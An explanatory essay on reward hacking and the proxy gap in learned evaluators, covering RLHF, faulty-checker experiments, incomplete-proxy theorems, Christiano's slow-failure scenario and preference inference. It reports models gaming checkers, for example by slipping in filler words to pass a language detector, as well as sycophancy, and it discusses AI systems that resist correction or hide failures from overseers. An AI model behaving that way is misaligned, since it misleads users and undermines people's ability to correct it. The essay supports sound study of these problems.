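# Gaming a learned evaluator: the gap between what is easy to measure and what people want

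## The steps from what people want to a learned score

A learned evaluator is a model that predicts how much people would approve of an answer and gives that prediction as a numerical score. Developers build these models because training a system takes far more judgements than people can supply. They use the scores to train another system or to choose among its outputs. This works as long as answers with higher scores are better for the people who receive them.

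Suppose a tenant asks a language model to summarise a forty-page lease. The summary is short, clear and friendly, but it gives the notice period for leaving as one month when the lease requires three. She has not read the lease, so she is pleased and clicks the thumbs-up, which records a false answer as a good one. An evaluator trained on many such records will give high scores to short, friendly summaries with welcome news, and a system trained on that evaluator's scores will write more of them.

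### Six steps, and what can go wrong at each

1. The tenant wants something, namely to know what she would be signing. Nobody observes the want itself; in the language of statistics it is a latent variable, which others must infer from what she does. Developers can go wrong here by serving only part of the want, or by serving someone else's, such as that of a paid rater who stands in for her.
2. She sees the summary and forms a belief about it. The belief can be false, and then she approves of the summary she thinks she has.
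3. She expresses a reaction. This can depart from her want even when her beliefs are true, because people click in haste or out of politeness, and sometimes pick what tempts them now over what they would endorse tomorrow.
4. The company records the reaction. A thumbs-up carries no reason and no strength, and a tenant who spots the mistake and closes the window may leave no record at all.
5. The evaluator learns from the records. It may come to reward a feature that merely accompanies approval, such as length or a confident tone. For answers unlike any in the records, its score is a guess.
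6. The policy, which is the system under training, changes so as to score higher. The error that enters here is one of selection: training moves the outputs towards those answers that the evaluator overrates, so a mistake that was rare in the records can become common in use.

The usual formal treatment combines all of this into one quantity. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r* for the unobserved objective and r̃ for the proxy used in training, and call the difference between them the proxy gap. They call the proxy misspecified whenever it ranks answers differently from r*. They treat padding, invented reasoning and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as different ways to exploit the same gap. That description is fair, but it is too coarse to guide repairs. More records would help an evaluator that has mistaken length for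 quality, but they would not help in the lease example, because a million tenants who have not read the lease would approve of the same false summary.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known method for training a system on a learned evaluator is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is after any stretch of text, and it writes by drawing one word at a time from these probabilities. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probabilities. Training changes the parameters to make some continuations more probable and others less.

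In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3 in three stages. First, labellers wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers. Next, the labellers ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, which is less work than writing one. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the labellers would prefer. In the final stage, the reward model took the labellers' place. It scored the language model's answers, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

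Ouyang and colleagues report that people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They write that their training procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. Labellers' ratings were also the main test of the finished model, so if labellers cannot tell that some kind of answer is false, the mistake enters the training data and the test will not reveal it.

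A ranking contains no scores, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's score increases relative to B's. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Fitting estimates the scores from people's choices. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers and 73 choose A. The difference in scores that makes this result most probable is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. Only differences matter, so scores of 12 and 11 would fit just as well. In practice,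 training fits a reward model's scores to many thousands of comparisons at once, each between answers to the same prompt, across a great many prompts.

The score r therefore comes entirely from people's choices. If 73 people out of 100 prefer lease summary A, which has the wrong notice period, because it reads better, the fitted difference is 1. It would also be 1 if they had checked both summaries against the lease and found A more accurate. The same split could also arise because everyone found A slightly better and wavered, or because 73 people found it much better and the other 27 found it useless. Wang and colleagues trace the gap in RLHF to this step, where varied wants that depend on context become a single number.

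In the last stage, developers usually add a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves from the starting model. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each answer the policy writes, developers divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model and take the logarithm of that ratio. They then average the results, which gives zero if the policy hasn't changed. They multiply this average by a weight they choose and subtract it from the score, so moving away from the starting model improves the total only if it raises the score by more than the penalty.

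The penalty is needed because the labellers compared answers typical of the starting model. Strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions where the reward model had few or no examples, and high scores there are unreliable. Researchers also use KL divergence to measure optimisation pressure, and they often plot results against it when they study overoptimisation, the range in which the score keeps rising while the true objective falls.

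The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. It therefore holds back improvements as well as tricks, and some tricks require only a small change. If the starting model opens one answer in ten with a flattering phrase that raises the score, a policy that opens every answer that way and otherwise writes as before has a KL divergence of only 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. The policy gets the higher score every time for a small penalty.

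### Goodhart in Sydney, Kerr on rewards

Writers on this subject nearly always cite Goodhart's law, usually as the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed a narrower version, which he meant as a joke, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. In his later account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), the law is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

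The regularity was an equation for the demand for money, which uses incomes and interest rates to predict how much money people and firms hold. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that he had estimated it for Britain while at the Bank of England and found it quite stable. The Bank used his work as one argument for replacing direct limits on bank lending with a reliance on interest rates, a change it made in 1971. Within two years, lending and the broad money total had grown far faster than the equation predicted. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the growth to the change of regime. Banks that were now free to compete offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and depositing it again, which raised the money total without any spending. He also noticed that such equations were failing in most developed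 countries, almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

The relationship in this episode could have broken down without anyone trying to fool the Bank. It held under one set of rules but failed when the authorities relied on it to change those rules. Similarly, a reward model captures a regularity in one system's answers, and developers then use it to change that system.

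In the same year, the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1975), about organisations whose incentives reward behaviour they do not want. His cases are soldiers, doctors, professors and clerks. One case, in Kerr's updated version of 1995, is an insurer that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, while those who received too much mostly kept quiet. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The fault was in the measure, which counted silence as accuracy, and unlike Goodhart's borrowers, the clerks knew what it missed.

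Kerr traces such systems to a fondness for simple, quantifiable standards and to some parts of a job being much easier to see than others. A university, for example, can count publications more easily than it can observe good teaching. He also argues, though people who cite him tend to forget it, that sometimes the rewarder is getting what it wants and the hope for something else is hypocrisy. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) goes further and argues that an organisation with two contradictory goals may be sensible to reward one and hope for the other. In either case, a mismatch between a reward and a stated aim does not establish that the reward has failed. Establishing that requires evidence of what the rewarder wants that does not come from the reward itself.

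### Random errors and errors that training can find

An evaluator can be wrong quite often and still be useful. If a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, but reverses one verdict in five at random, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. This shrinks the advantage of being correct from 1 to 0.6, but no style of writing will raise a wrong answer's average above 0.2. Another checker might be accurate except that it accepts any answer containing a certain word. It may make fewer mistakes at first, but a wrong answer containing that word earns 1 every time, and a policy that happens to use the word will earn reward for using it again.

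Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this difference directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained small language models on sums with long decimals, where the right answer is always known, and planted errors in the checker. With an accurate checker, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors slowed them down, but they ended at a similar level. The same happened with errors that consistently rejected correct answers of a certain form, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. In that case, one model switched to Chinese and another got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words, and both then improved at arithmetic.

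Wrongly accepted answers caused the damage. When the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly", the share of correct answers stopped rising at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the share fell to 0.6%. With an accurate checker, it was 85.6%. These figures are reported in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers. The results differed because a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, whereas with "python" it began writing code-like text followed by an invented result. The reward therefore reinforced a way of answering that gets sums wrong. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and whether answers that show it are better or worse than average.

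One of their comparisons gives a reason not to judge an evaluator by its error rate. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true sum led to a plateau. When it accepted near misses on only one side, it passed fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up worse.

Random errors in the reward can also do harm if there are enough of them. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, four points below its score with clean rewards. Another model collapsed at 30%. Most of the evidence in their survey concerns checkers that return yes or no, whereas a reward model returns a graded score. Nobody introduced the reward model's errors on purpose, and nobody knows where they are.

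People usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the highest score to the answer that people preferred. This measure counts every mistake equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) use a simplified mathematical setting to show that mistakes differ greatly in their effects. Scoring a bad answer too high does harm, but scoring a mediocre answer too low can help if the policy writes it often, because the low score keeps training from settling on that answer. When they adjusted ranking accuracy to reflect how harmful each mistake was, it usually tracked the quality of the trained model better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

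They also prove that a wrong score for an answer makes little difference to the result if the starting model almost never writes that answer. The longer the training, the rarer the answer has to be for this guarantee to hold. The guarantee covers gradual training, but developers can also use an evaluator to pick the best of many outputs. If one answer in a thousand is bad but scores above every good one, picking the top scorer from a thousand independent attempts will produce a bad answer 63% of the time.

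## Maximising one measured good out of two

An evaluator can be accurate about everything it measures and still mislead because it omits something people want. The harm depends on what happens to the omitted good as an optimiser increases the measured ones. A model with two goods is enough to show the main possibilities.

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, supposes that people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and that the true utility of a state of the world is the sum x + y. Resources are limited, so only some combinations are feasible:

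$$2^x + 2^y \le 20, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad y \ge 0$$

Because of the powers of two, each further unit of a good takes twice the resources of the one before. The best feasible state uses 10 units of resources on each good, which puts x and y at about 3.32 and utility at 6.64. Suppose that nobody can measure beauty (y), so the designers have the optimiser maximise x alone. It ends with y at zero and x at about 4.25. The table shows one possible route to this state from (3, 3), in which the optimiser uses up spare resources before it reduces beauty.

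| Stage | Happiness x (the proxy) | Beauty y | True utility x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| No spare resources left | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Beauty down to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Beauty down to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| End | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage. Utility rises with it at first, then falls well below its starting value. The last stage gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 of happiness, which still raises the proxy. If the process starts at (2, 2), where utility is only 4, it reaches the same end point, but people are slightly better off than they were at the start.

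### Why the missing good goes to its lowest value

The example is a small case of the general model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the model, people care about n features of the world, and more of any feature is better but uses more resources. Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The proxy rises with some of the features and leaves out at least one. The optimiser moves through feasible states, by any route, until the proxy is as high as it can be.

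Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose the process settled with beauty above its minimum. Reducing beauty slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on happiness would raise the proxy, so the state did not maximise it. The argument works for any number of features, as long as the missing ones draw on the same limited resources as the measured ones.

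Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four features, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Utility is highest, at 20, when each feature is set at 5. Maximising the sum of the two measured features sets them at about 7.07 each and the other two at 0, which lowers utility to 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example, utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. Every other pair of features they tried as a proxy also ended in a loss of utility.

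The theorem alone does not prove harm, and they say so. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Maximising the proxy drives x to its minimum, which also maximises utility, because a unit of y uses the same resources as a unit of x and adds twice as much utility.

### When the loss is real

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad. More exactly, if the floors are ignored, the feasible states with at least a given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set, for every level. They prove that the condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy, maximising it can do unlimited damage. This means that it will push utility down to any given level or below, provided that the floor of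 a missing feature is low enough. If beauty in the first example could go down to −10, utility would fall to about −5.7, since happiness can never exceed 4.32 however much beauty the optimiser gives up.

Neth objects that much depends on that proviso. The first example satisfies compactness, yet with a floor at zero the process improves on a start at (2, 2). He also objects that compactness can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get. To show this, he applies the logistic function, which also turns scores into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model, to x + y. Every total then lies between 0 and 1, and the ranking of states stays the same. The proxy still leads to the same poor corner, but compactness now fails, so the condition misses a case it should cover.

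He proposes two conditions based directly on how much the missing features matter. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one missing feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy puts all of them on their floors, so it can't lead to a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some missing feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that feature on its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. In the first example, no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4.

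Neth illustrates Actual Balance with a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by accepting slightly less significant papers in order to publish more, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance. He finds the condition plausible because there is usually some reason for the way things are. But whether it holds has to be judged case by case and can't be derived from the mathematics, because anyone who grants Actual Balance has very nearly granted the conclusion. For example, a village without a doctor might well gain from a clinic that maximises the number of patients it sees, even if nobody there has time to answer questions.

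The two conditions correspond to two ways of measuring loss. The loss against the ideal is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state the proxy leads to, which is about 2.4 in the example wherever the process starts. The loss against the status quo is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2). Someone deciding whether to use the optimiser at all needs the loss against the status quo. A designer can use the loss against the ideal to judge how much a better measure is worth. Neth shows that finding and maximising the true utility is worthwhile as long as the extra resources required are worth no more than this loss.

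These results describe where the process ends but not how soon it gets there, and developers who train with a KL penalty are trying to stop well short of that point. The model also covers only proxies that leave something out, while other proxies merely correlate with what people want or include something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that includes something extra. An agent can earn a large reward M at its final goal, but each success then keeps it in an ordinary state for a very long time. It can also stay at an instrumental goal, which matters only as a means. If the proxy gives a reward of M/20 for being at the instrumental goal and is otherwise correct, the agent gets the highest average score by staying there and never going on to the final goal.

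### Changing the proxy, or stopping in time

If the harm comes from cutting the features missing from the proxy, one remedy is to hold those features fixed. An optimiser that started at (3, 3) and had to keep beauty at 3 would stop with a utility of 6.58, close to the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that gains in a suitable proxy are then real gains. They also admit that it is hard to keep a system from changing a large set of things that nobody has listed.

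The other remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. It relies on the *sensitivity* of each feature, which is how much utility rises when a small amount of resources is spent on it. At (4, 2), a little extra spending on beauty adds four times as much utility as the same spending on happiness. A designer who knew this would switch the proxy from x to y, and could stop at the best state, where the two sensitivities are equal. Each proxy is reliable only near the state for which the designer chose it, so the optimiser must not change the world faster than people can respond. It must also not waste resources, because a wasteful optimiser might destroy a vast amount of a good missing from the proxy for a tiny gain in the proxy. Switching it off immediately would then be the only choice with a guaranteed result.

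Their strongest result combines the two remedies. If the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive features, and everything else stays constant, the process converges on the best feasible state. Neth replies that this assumes the original difficulty is already solved. The designer must be able to measure any feature when it becomes the most or least sensitive, and must know every sensitivity, which requires measuring the true utility. With only two goods, the proxy would contain both and so would be the true utility.

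He prefers a more modest rule that he calls "chill optimization". The designers build the best proxy they can, run the optimiser until things start getting worse, then stop and see whether they can build a better proxy. They need to know only whether utility is rising or falling. On the route from (2, 2) that uses up spare resources first, this rule would leave people at (4, 2) with a utility of 6, compared with 4.25 at the end of the route. A gain is not guaranteed, because utility may fall from the first step.

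It can be hard to tell even whether utility is rising or falling when it depends on things that nobody can measure. The effects of optimisation may be delayed, and utility may fall for some other reason, such as a natural disaster. The rule also requires a system that people can switch off and an institution that is free to do so. Neth also considers using several proxies at once, but they can all leave out the same thing.

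### Christiano's argument that machine learning widens the gap

People chased incomplete measures long before computers did, as Kerr's insurance clerks show. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that machine learning will make the problem much larger. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many kinds of persuasion and keep what works, or they can build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for actions that will win his vote. Both methods suit any goal that people can measure quickly. They don't suit helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Judging that requires understanding why the advice should lead to a good result.

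Christiano gives other pairs, such as reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, or raising reported life satisfaction and helping people live well. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies, so he expects it to increase people's power to achieve measurable goals much faster than their power to achieve other goals. In the two-good model, this makes happiness much easier to produce but leaves beauty as hard to produce as before.

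The catastrophe he describes is slow. Companies pursue profit as a measure of their value to customers, and police forces pursue a reported sense of security. For a while people notice the distortions, improve the proxies and add restrictions. Eventually the systems become too complex for anyone to correct by reasoning, so people leave correction to trial and error as well, which needs its own measurable target. Police systems might then raise the sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. People really do get richer for a time while they lose their influence over the future, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

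### Would people notice and correct it?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* opens with an example of maximising one measured good out of two. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving large optimisation problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, and the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. The essay argues that people treat most new methods similarly, applying them widely, finding out where they fail and then stopping, rarely with large-scale harm.

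Dantzig could read the menu before he ate anything, and ignoring it cost him nothing. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, considers a world in which AI runs a very large part of the economy, and gives five reasons why people might not correct a bad proxy there:

- Companies and governments that give up a profitable proxy fall behind those that keep it.
- People who benefit from the proxy lobby against regulation.
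- The available figures look good, because they are the ones the systems maximise, so people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on the systems, and people lose the skills to replace them.
- The systems may themselves resist correction, since it would lower their scores.

Clarke looks for these mechanisms in history and calls the evidence far from decisive. When the British colonised New Zealand, each Māori tribe had reason to sell land for guns, because tribes without guns suffered devastating defeats. But the sales left the Māori as a whole with much less influence over the country. This is good evidence that competition can prevent a collective response. It is weaker evidence about proxies, because the British were people pursuing their own aims.

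American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. In New York, according to a podcast that Clarke relies on, reported crime fell 80% one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. If those figures are right, the reported figure exaggerated an improvement that was still large. Clarke thinks the pressure on officers may have made cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat, even if crime fell. He thinks the pressure on academics to publish, by contrast, may do more good than harm.

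Other critics doubt that the gap must widen. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Tobias Baumann says that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agrees that AI need not have this problem. He says he is describing what is most likely to go wrong with methods that try many things and do more of what works. His median expectation is still that people avoid catastrophe. Jan Kulveit suggests that human values might be a complex combination of measurable goals and models of the world. If so, a rich enough set of proxies might represent them, and no feature in the two-good model would be permanently missing.

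Carl Shulman expects people who have fairly well-aligned AI to use it immediately to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation for clicks. Another commenter replies that such systems may pursue the wrong target in this work too, unless people can check their solutions. The commenter adds that if people can check the solutions, supervising the systems would have been fairly easy in the first place.

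The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists have long studied agents, people paid to assist others, and know that employers get less of what they want when they can't see everything an agent knows and does. Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old who needs agents to manage a fortune, and thinks it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average with cleverer ones. Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, replies that nobody can count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. Much also depends on how the child chooses agents, because if the child goes by their own reports, a cleverer agent may be better at managing the fortune or only at writing reports.

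*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* also reported no clear sign of the trend by the end of the 2010s. That objection is much weaker now, and Neth's cases of proxy failure include language models that flatter and deceive because users like it. The essay's remaining question is why measurability should matter more than machine learning's other weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data. One answer is that better systems may learn from less data, but greater capability does not automatically provide a measure of what a system's score leaves out.

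Dantzig recognised that the vinegar was a mistake because the algorithm had no influence over his idea of a sensible dinner. In Christiano's police example, people would normally notice that the police were failing because they felt less secure, but their sense of security is the target being optimised. A rule to stop when things seem to be getting worse would not stop systems with such a target, because they would be making things seem better.

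## Inferring a procrastinating writer's preferences

In the model with two goods, everyone knew the formula for utility, and the only problem was that nobody could measure beauty. Real people's preferences don't come with a known formula, so developers have to infer them from people's behavior. A small calculation shows why this is hard.

Someone at a canteen takes cake over fruit eight times in ten. Suppose that two things draw her towards the cake. One is her preference, meaning how much more she wants cake than fruit when she thinks about it calmly. It is negative if she wants fruit more. The other is a bias, the temptation of seeing the cake in front of her. A third quantity, the strength of choice, sets how consistently she follows the combined pull. At zero she picks at random, and at very high values she picks the same thing nearly every time. The probability that she takes cake is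 then the logistic function of strength × (preference + bias). Her odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or four to one, so

$$\text{strength} \times (\text{preference} + \text{bias}) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

One equation cannot settle three unknowns. These are four of the solutions:

| Strength | Bias | Preference | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.39 | Cake |
| 2 | 0 | 0.69 | Cake |
| 1 | 2 | −0.61 | Fruit |
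| 0.5 | 2 | 0.77 | Cake |

Every row predicts that she will choose cake 80% of the time, so a manager can use any of them to decide how many cakes to bake. But to give her the lunch she would choose on reflection, the manager has to know which row is true, and watching her at the counter for another month won't help. Having her order a day ahead, out of sight of the cake, might help. If that removes the temptation and changes nothing else, she will choose cake 80% of the time under the first row and 35% under the third. The manager would have to assume that ordering ahead removes the temptation, though, because the canteen's records don't show whether it does.

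*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes Boltzmann rationality, the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where U is the option's expected utility and β sets how strongly choices favor options with higher utility, and it has no term for bias. The Bradley–Terry model is the same rule for two options with β set to 1, so anyone who fits a reward model in the standard way makes the assumption in the first row of the table. If raters are drawn to long answers that they would not endorse on reflection, the reward model will treat this bias as a preference for long answers.

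### Good predictions from a wrong model

The canteen records leave her preference ambiguous even if the formula is right, and a wrong formula creates a different problem. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls a model well specified if some setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data, and misspecified if none does. With a well-specified model and enough data, the parameters that predict best are also the true ones, under some technical conditions. A misspecified model may have no true setting, and its best-fitting one depends on which situations happen to be in the data, just as the best straight line through part of a curve depends on which part it is. More data from the same situations does not help, which distinguishes this error from overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of a small sample.

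One of Steinhardt's examples is a model of people buying drinks that leaves out the temperature outside. Suppose a customer buys the iced drink nine times in ten on warm days and one time in ten on cool days. If half the days are warm, she buys it half the time overall, so the fitted model treats her as indifferent between the drinks, even though she has a clear preference every day. The model's forecasts are right on average if the mix of weather stays the same, but they fail in a heatwave. If the records include something that coincided with warm weather, such as a summer discount, the model may attribute the iced drink purchases to that instead. Steinhardt warns against assuming that a variable is a person's utility function just because it has been labelled as one.

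### Alice's nine days

The procrastinating writer comes from an essay on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by Steinhardt and Evans on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. IRL uses a record of someone's behaviour to estimate the reward they were pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. In Bayesian IRL, researchers give each candidate reward a starting probability, multiply it by the probability that someone with that reward would have taken each observed action, and compare the results. The calculation needs a behavioural model, a rule for how someone with a given reward would act.

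Alice has nine days to finish a somewhat tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1, or relaxes, which has a utility of 0. If she does the work by the ninth day, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the last. The aim is to infer R, how much she cares about finishing, from this behavior.

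Steinhardt and Evans infer Alice's preferences using two models of her behaviour. In the first, she is an optimal agent apart from an unknown amount of random noise. In the second, she is either that or a hyperbolic discounter, who gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). This weight falls steeply at first and slowly later, so a delay from today to tomorrow matters much more to a hyperbolic discounter than a one-day delay next month.

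Some illustrative numbers show why such a person puts things off. Suppose k is 1, the reward R is 2.5, and the reward arrives a day after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to Alice. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she plans to do it tomorrow. The next day the two values haven't changed, so she puts it off again. On the ninth day she can't postpone it any longer, and she works because 0.25 is better than nothing. She cared about the paper throughout, since the reward is two and a half times as large as the effort.

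An optimal agent without noise would work on the first day if she wanted the reward enough, and otherwise would not work at all. Under the first model, Alice's first day of relaxing is therefore evidence that R is low, and the evidence builds up as she goes on relaxing. After six days, it is almost certain under this model that R is too low to make writing the paper worthwhile. When she then writes it, the only explanation left is that her choices were mostly noise, so the estimate of R jumps back to about what the researchers assumed before the nine days of observation.

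Under the second model, the estimate never reaches this false certainty, because eight days of relaxing could mean either that Alice doesn't care or that she discounts steeply. The difference matters most before the deadline, while she can still use help. On the sixth day, an assistant built on the first model would have no reason to mention the paper, but one built on the second would have reason to ask about it. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two models.

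### Ninety-nine dull days

Alice's last day at least showed that something was wrong with the first model, but in another of their examples the data barely show the error. Someone does a boring task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all of them, but only if it is also right about how the tasks lead to the goal. If it made two wrong predictions, its accuracy would fall to 98%, and developers who chose by accuracy would keep the model that has the person's values wrong.

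The mistake becomes apparent when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the first model predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the boring task. An assistant relying on this model might even look for more boring tasks to offer.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real data are richer than this. People study for an exam differently from how they read for pleasure, so more detailed predictions should favour the model with the right goal. Steinhardt and Evans find the objection reasonable but note that a similar hope failed in language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet the most successful language models predicted each word from the preceding words without built-in trees, and models that used trees generally performed worse. One possible remedy is to give more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the person's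 goals.

The kind of data a company has also matters. It usually has short snapshots of many people and few long records of any one person. Suppose polls show that support for Hillary Clinton rose by two percentage points after a speech. Perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or 6% did while 4% switched away. Polls that ask different people each time can't distinguish these cases. Most feedback on a language model's answers has the same limitation, because a thumbs-up on day 40 of a project is little evidence of what the project is for.

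Beliefs are latent variables too. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the model assumes she knew it was closed, it will infer that she wanted a walk. A person who takes a useless medicine may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill or may like its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. The tenant who approved of the false lease summary is a similar case. Preferences are even harder to infer when people care about something they cannot observe.

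### The same behaviour from opposite preferences

The second model of Alice did better because Steinhardt and Evans put hyperbolic discounting into it by hand. Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people's behaviour alone does not contain enough information for a program to work out both what they want and how they go wrong.

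They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including reasoning, habits and biases. Together they produce the person's policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation, so that p(R) = π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows all of π and therefore has nothing more to learn by watching. The remaining task is to split π into p and R. Three of the possible splits, applied to Alice, look like this:

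| Planner | Reward | Alice on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to relax for eight days and then work, and she did |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | The same numbers with a minus sign | She wanted to do the opposite every day and failed every time |
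| Indifferent: produces the same actions whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts as she does anyway |

The greedy planner is a very simple kind of rational planner. The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so it fits every reward function, and behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Any sensible account of Alice, with planner p and reward R, predicts the same behaviour as an account with planner −p and reward −R. The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward, so the two minus signs cancel.

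When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, so its program can't be much shorter than a description of π. The pairs in the table need only a line or two more than that description, so they are among the shortest. A negative twin only adds minus signs, so it is about as short as the original, and we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Alice wants from its exact opposite.

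They also argue that a sensible account would be longer than those in the table, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include such details. This part of the argument is only a conjecture, and the problem of the negative twin does not depend on it. The argument as a whole assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right account of Alice is a single character long.

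An earlier version of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), re-examines a study in which Evans and others inferred simulated agents' preferences among restaurants with decent success. That study allowed three types of planner. One was noisily rational, one was liable to give in to a nearby doughnut shop without expecting to, and one gave in but knew this about itself. Each type had two versions, one that knew the area fully and one that was unsure which restaurants were open. None of the six planners was anti-rational, so the inference had far fewer ways to go wrong. Even so, some results took the form "either the choices are very noisy or the agent is naive", which is the same kind of ambiguity as in the cake table. Armstrong and Mindermann do not mean this as a criticism, because nobody can infer preferences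 without some assumptions.

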